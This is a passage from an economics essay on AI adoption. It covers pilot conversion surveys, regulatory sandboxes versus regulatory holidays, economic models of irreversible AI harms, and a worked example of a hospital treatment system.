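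They attribute the gap to differences in support. NE Health treated experimentation as part of people's jobs and considered it in evaluations and promotions. It also offered ongoing workshops, technical experts, shared scoring guides and a formal process for screening risks. LegalCo gave some initial training but little help afterwards, and many participants said their AI work did not count in reviews or pay decisions.

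The study covers only two organisations, so it cannot establish which kind of support mattered most, or rule out the effects of other differences between hospitals and law firms. Lawyers who bill by the hour, for example, may give up more income when they experiment. The number of tools is also a poor measure of their value. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that regulation is the main obstacle, since the more successful organisation was in health care, which Agrawal and Gans give as an example of a field with slow approvals. Well-managed organisations seem able to achieve a lot under existing rules, at least for internal tools.

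The burden on staff may persist after the trials end. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* describes a study of a technology company, based on observation and more than 40 interviews between April and December. The researchers found that AI led employees to take on more tasks, and warned that the extra work can cause burnout and poorer decisions. Tired employees are also likely to be worse at checking AI's proposals.

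### How many pilots reach full use

Recent surveys find that many firms run AI pilots but far fewer put most of them into full use. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations that use AI, 44 percent were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier, while 34 percent were piloting it and 22 percent were experimenting. Thirty-seven percent of respondents said that AI had affected their organisation's profits, about the same as the year before. That could be the dip in a J-curve, or many of the uses may not be worth much.

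The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business leaders in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Of these, 25 percent said their organisation had moved at least 40 percent of its AI experiments into production, and 54 percent expected to reach that level within three to six months. The venture capital firm Madrona surveyed 150 senior decision-makers for its *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, and 83 percent of their companies had converted fewer than half of their pilots over the previous 12 months. Both firms have a commercial interest in AI adoption.

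An MIT study reported a much bleaker figure, that 95 percent of organisations get no return from generative AI. That figure deserves little weight because, as Wing Venture Capital's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* points out, the study's survey questions do not seem to match its chart or the various ways it states the finding.

A low conversion rate can even be a good sign. In the worked example, testing a proposal with a 0.2 chance of success was worthwhile, although four out of five such tests end in rejection. One technology chief told Wing that his company was running 1,000 experiments and that a 10 percent success rate would be good. Another reported 75 percent, because his company chose its pilots carefully. The company with the lower rate could easily make more useful discoveries.

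Deloitte's explanation for stalled pilots is more troubling for Agrawal and Gans. A pilot typically uses a small team and cleaned-up data, and runs separately from the firm's other systems. Full use requires integration, security reviews and compliance checks, so a project the firm expected to take three months can take 18. Because pilots are relatively cheap and safe, companies keep funding new ones when they should be expanding those that worked. These companies already run plenty of experiments, but under conditions too easy to show whether a proposal will work in practice.

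## Regulatory sandboxes and regulatory holidays

Agrawal and Gans propose two ways to let firms run trials that existing rules would block or delay. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test products under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time while a regulator supervises. A regulatory holiday suspends certain rules so that firms and regulators can learn before permanent rules take effect.

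Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first sandbox in 2015, for companies developing financial technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) write in *Robust Technology Regulation* that firms could test a product for six months, within limits such as a cap on customers, and then had to seek approval to sell it more widely. Knight and Mitchell write in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandbox firms usually get some mix of lighter rules, limited liability, advice from regulators and faster decisions.

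The design of a regulatory holiday is less settled than that of a sandbox. Dazza Greenwood (2025), who used an AI agent to summarise *The Digitalist Papers*, describes Agrawal and Gans's version only as a temporary suspension of certain regulations to allow learning and experimentation. The table compares a typical sandbox with the simplest policy that fits this description.

| | Typical sandbox | Simple holiday |
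|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Firms that the regulator selects | Every firm that the rule covers |
| Which rules change | Those that obstruct a particular test, often with new safeguards in their place | One rule or set of rules, for everybody |
| Who supervises | The regulator, test by test | Nobody in particular, though other laws still apply |
| What firms report | Results and serious incidents | Nothing, unless the government makes it a condition |
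| How the relief ends | The firm stops or gets full permission | The old rule returns or a new one replaces it |

Writers do not always distinguish regulatory sandboxes from regulatory holidays. A University of Illinois blog post defines a sandbox as a limited period in which businesses operate without regulations, which is closer to a holiday.

### Which problems the policies address

Regulatory sandboxes and holidays could both help where restrictions or slow approvals block a worthwhile trial. A sandbox can give the firms it admits a quicker decision, but someone has to process the applications, so an agency that already has a backlog may develop a second one. A holiday avoids this problem because firms don't have to apply.

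Neither policy does much about information spillovers. No rule stops the supermarket chain in the earlier example from running a trial that would mostly benefit its rivals, so suspending rules would not help.

A sandbox could, however, reduce secrecy by offering firms regulatory relief in return for publishing their results. Keeping a successful method secret was worth 8 to the supermarket chain, so a firm in a similar position in a regulated industry would agree to publish if the relief was worth more than 8. Under a simple holiday, firms get the relief without having to publish anything.

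In the conclusion that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Agrawal and Gans write that the goal is "not to pick winners or give the AI sector a free pass". In return for regulatory relief, they want firms to share what they learn and policymakers to use it to revise the rules. A holiday without reporting would not achieve this. A sandbox could, but it is hard to run one without picking winners, because someone has to decide which firms get in.

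### The record of existing sandboxes

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed ten years of experience with financial sandboxes and found evidence that they help participating firms. The most prominent study, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that British sandbox firms could raise money more easily. Koh and Sanguanmoo put the gain at 15 percent.

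Firms in the sandbox may have raised more money because it reduced investors' uncertainty about them and the rules they would face. But the economists could not rule out that investors treated admission as an endorsement. In that case, the extra money is not evidence that experiments are valuable, and some of it may have come at the expense of firms outside the sandbox.

Allen's larger complaint is that studies of funding and patents cannot show whether consumers benefited or regulation improved. Allen also doubts that regulators learn much, because sandbox firms are not representative of their industry and regulators who work closely with them may come to favour them. Regulators face limits on sharing what they learn. An attempt to run tests across several countries attracted 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

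Regulators are more positive about sandboxes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) for the finding that 88 percent of regulators said sandboxes had attracted new innovators and experimentation. Fifty-five percent said sandboxes had helped lower barriers to entry, and half of the agencies with sandboxes had revised regulations using evidence from them.

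The last figure is the best reply to Allen, because it suggests that regulators do learn. But a revised rule is not necessarily better, and the regulators were judging their own programmes. Most of the programmes were also new. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* reports 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, more than half of them created in 2018 and 2019 and another fifth in the first half of 2020.

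Such surveys are also small. CGAP and the World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) received 31 responses from the 62 financial regulators contacted, so half of the respondents would be about 15 agencies.

Sandboxes can also be expensive, as CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* (2019) indicates. An agency with few experts may have to move them from ordinary approvals to the sandbox, which would slow approvals for every firm outside it.

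### AI sandboxes in law

Utah already has an AI sandbox, in which a state office signs "mitigation agreements" that relax particular rules for individual companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* considers these agreements reasonable for pilots and data collection, but warns that they risk favouritism and take too much paperwork to work on a large scale. It recommends moving, as data come in, from waivers for named companies to waivers for any firm that meets a performance standard, which would make the policy more like a regulatory holiday with conditions.

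The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to run an AI sandbox or share one with other members by 2 August 2026.

In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in 2025. As introduced, the bill would let companies choose which federal regulations to seek waivers from. They would have to submit regular safety reports and report serious harm within 72 hours. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years, which is hardly temporary. Even the Cato Institute, which supports a federal sandbox, warns that presidents could use the waivers to favour particular firms and that the bill provides no money to run the programme.

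### When it is better to wait

A trial can hurt people who never agreed to take part, and some harm is irreversible. Economists have modelled whether this justifies slower adoption of AI.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster reveals this, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the technology more likely to be safe. A sector should switch when

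*N* − *O* > *R* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*m* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates, and *r* is society's discount rate. The damage is *m* times the new technology's output, and *R* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from getting trapped, which includes the lost output of the old technology and the continuing damage.

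Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back, which makes *R* 0.5 percent. They set *r* at 4 percent, *g*<sub>O</sub> at 2 percent and *g*<sub>N</sub> at 2.6 percent. If the new technology already produces twice as much as the old, so that *N* is 2 and *O* is 1, the gain from switching is 1. The expected cost is 0.96 if the damage would be twice the sector's output and 1.68 if it would be three times, so a sector facing the smaller damage should switch now and one facing the larger should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and by then the sector that waited should have switched too.

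In Acemoglu and Lensman's own example, the two technologies start out equally productive, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60, because the potential damage grows along with the technology. These long delays depend on the technologies starting out equal. If the new technology starts out twice as productive and grows at 2.6 percent, the same formula gives about 23 years.

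In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The model's "regulatory sandbox" can improve matters by letting low-damage sectors use the technology freely while banning it in high-damage sectors until a set date. This is a regulatory holiday for some sectors and a moratorium for others, rather than a sandbox in the usual sense. It also requires the regulator to know in advance which sectors are dangerous.

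Gans's paper on AI adoption changes one assumption of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which society learns by waiting, no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, or learning from real-world use. In his two-period model, learning by doing makes the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equal to the level of use, so half of full use gives a 50 percent chance.

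As an illustration, suppose full use of an AI system is worth 1 per period if it is safe and −3 if it is harmful, and there is a 26 percent chance that it is harmful. Using it for one period is worth −0.04 on average, so a regulator who could learn nothing should never allow it. Suppose laboratory tests, where they are possible, have a 50 percent chance of detecting the harm during the first period. The table ignores discounting.

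| How the regulator learns | Is use reversible? | Best choice in the first period | Expected value over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | No use | 0 |
| From use | Yes | Full use | 0.70 |
| From use | No | About half of full use | 0.14 |
| In the laboratory | Either | No use | 0.35 |

When only use can reveal whether a technology is harmful, some use is worthwhile even at a small expected loss. Irreversibility reduces how much use is worthwhile, but not to zero. If a regulator expects a gain from the start, however, irreversibility makes learning by doing a reason to begin more slowly.

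The main disagreement is therefore about where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early adoption helps society learn, it may make sense to experiment in a few sectors.

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. But in the formal model, with the numbers above, a trial at less than about 5 percent of full use could never change the regulator's decision, because it would be so unlikely to reveal harm. The best argument for a sandbox seems to be that it can produce more information for each person exposed to risk, since close monitoring of a few hundred people can reveal more than casual use by thousands.

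Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who knows less than the firm. They assume that the technology is irreversible, both sides learn as the firm develops it, and the firm is more willing to take risks. In the earlier worked example, the firm would adopt an untested proposal if its chance of success was above 1/3. If society's loss from a failure was 200 instead of 50, the chance would have to be at least 2/3 for adoption to be worthwhile for society. If the firm goes ahead, the regulator cannot tell whether the firm thinks the chance is 0.5 or 0.9.

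Their solution is to let the firm proceed freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator raises or lowers as its own evidence changes. They prove that this gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm learns. They also find that subsidies inside the sandbox do harm, because a firm paid to continue is less likely to stop after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, like Acemoglu and Lensman, worry that firms deploy products too widely because they bear only part of the harm. Agrawal and Gans want to reward experimentation because they think firms do too little of it when they get only part of the benefit. These concerns are compatible, since the same firm could run too few trials and then deploy a product too widely. A government could address both problems by paying for published results, good or bad, while keeping a hard limit on use.

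None of these models deals with consent. They add up benefits and harms, so an injury to a volunteer counts the same as an injury to someone who never knew about the trial.

### A treatment system in a hospital

Suppose hospitals need a regulator's approval to use an AI system that proposes treatments. A sandbox might let three hospitals use it for 1,500 patients for six months, provided that the patients consent, a doctor approves each treatment, and the hospitals report serious harm within 72 hours. A two-year holiday would instead lift the approval requirement for every hospital, and perhaps 500,000 patients would get treatments the system proposed.

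Suppose 10 in 1,000 of these patients would normally suffer serious harm, and the AI raises this to 40. In the sandbox, 60 patients would suffer harm instead of the 15 the regulator expected, so the problem would be obvious. The regulator could probably stop the trial before that many were harmed. Under a holiday without reporting, as many as 15,000 extra patients could suffer harm before the rule applied again.

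If the AI raised the rate only to 11 in 1,000, the sandbox would produce 16 or 17 cases on average. That is too close to the usual 15 to distinguish from chance, so the regulator might approve the system. The holiday would produce about 5,500 cases instead of the usual 5,000, a difference far too large to be chance. But somebody would have to collect the figures, and by then about 500 more people would have suffered serious harm.

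A regulator can reduce this problem by expanding the sandbox in stages, as drug regulators do when they allow trials on progressively larger groups. Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit would work this way in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration went further with its emergency authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines, which the Cato Institute describes as arguably a sandbox. The authorisation combined very wide use with close monitoring, though the vaccines had already been through large clinical trials.

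The two policies would also reach different hospitals. Those that apply to a sandbox are likely to have good records and enthusiastic staff, so the AI may perform worse at other hospitals. A holiday would include hospitals with poor records and few specialists, where the AI might help most or do the most damage.

A regulatory holiday could be hard to end. After two years, hundreds of hospitals might have reorganised their staff around the system, and restoring the old rule would disrupt all of them. In Gans's model, this difficulty of reversing course is a reason to start on a smaller scale.

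Consent is easier to arrange in a sandbox, but it does not protect everybody. If the AI orders more scans for patients in the trial, a patient who refused to take part may still have to wait longer for a scan.

A sandbox of this kind tests the AI but does not show which rule hospitals should follow afterwards. Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation* contrasts sandboxes with policy experiments, which test new regulations in controlled settings for a limited time, and proposes a tool that combines the strengths of both. For example, the regulator could randomly assign some hospitals to have a doctor approve every treatment in advance, and let the others carry out the AI's routine proposals and review them later. Comparing the two groups would show how much safety advance approval adds and how much of doctors' time it takes.

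This would provide the kind of evidence about regulation that Allen finds missing. But it would need far more than three hospitals, and Brookings notes that sandboxes and policy experiments have sometimes failed to attract companies.
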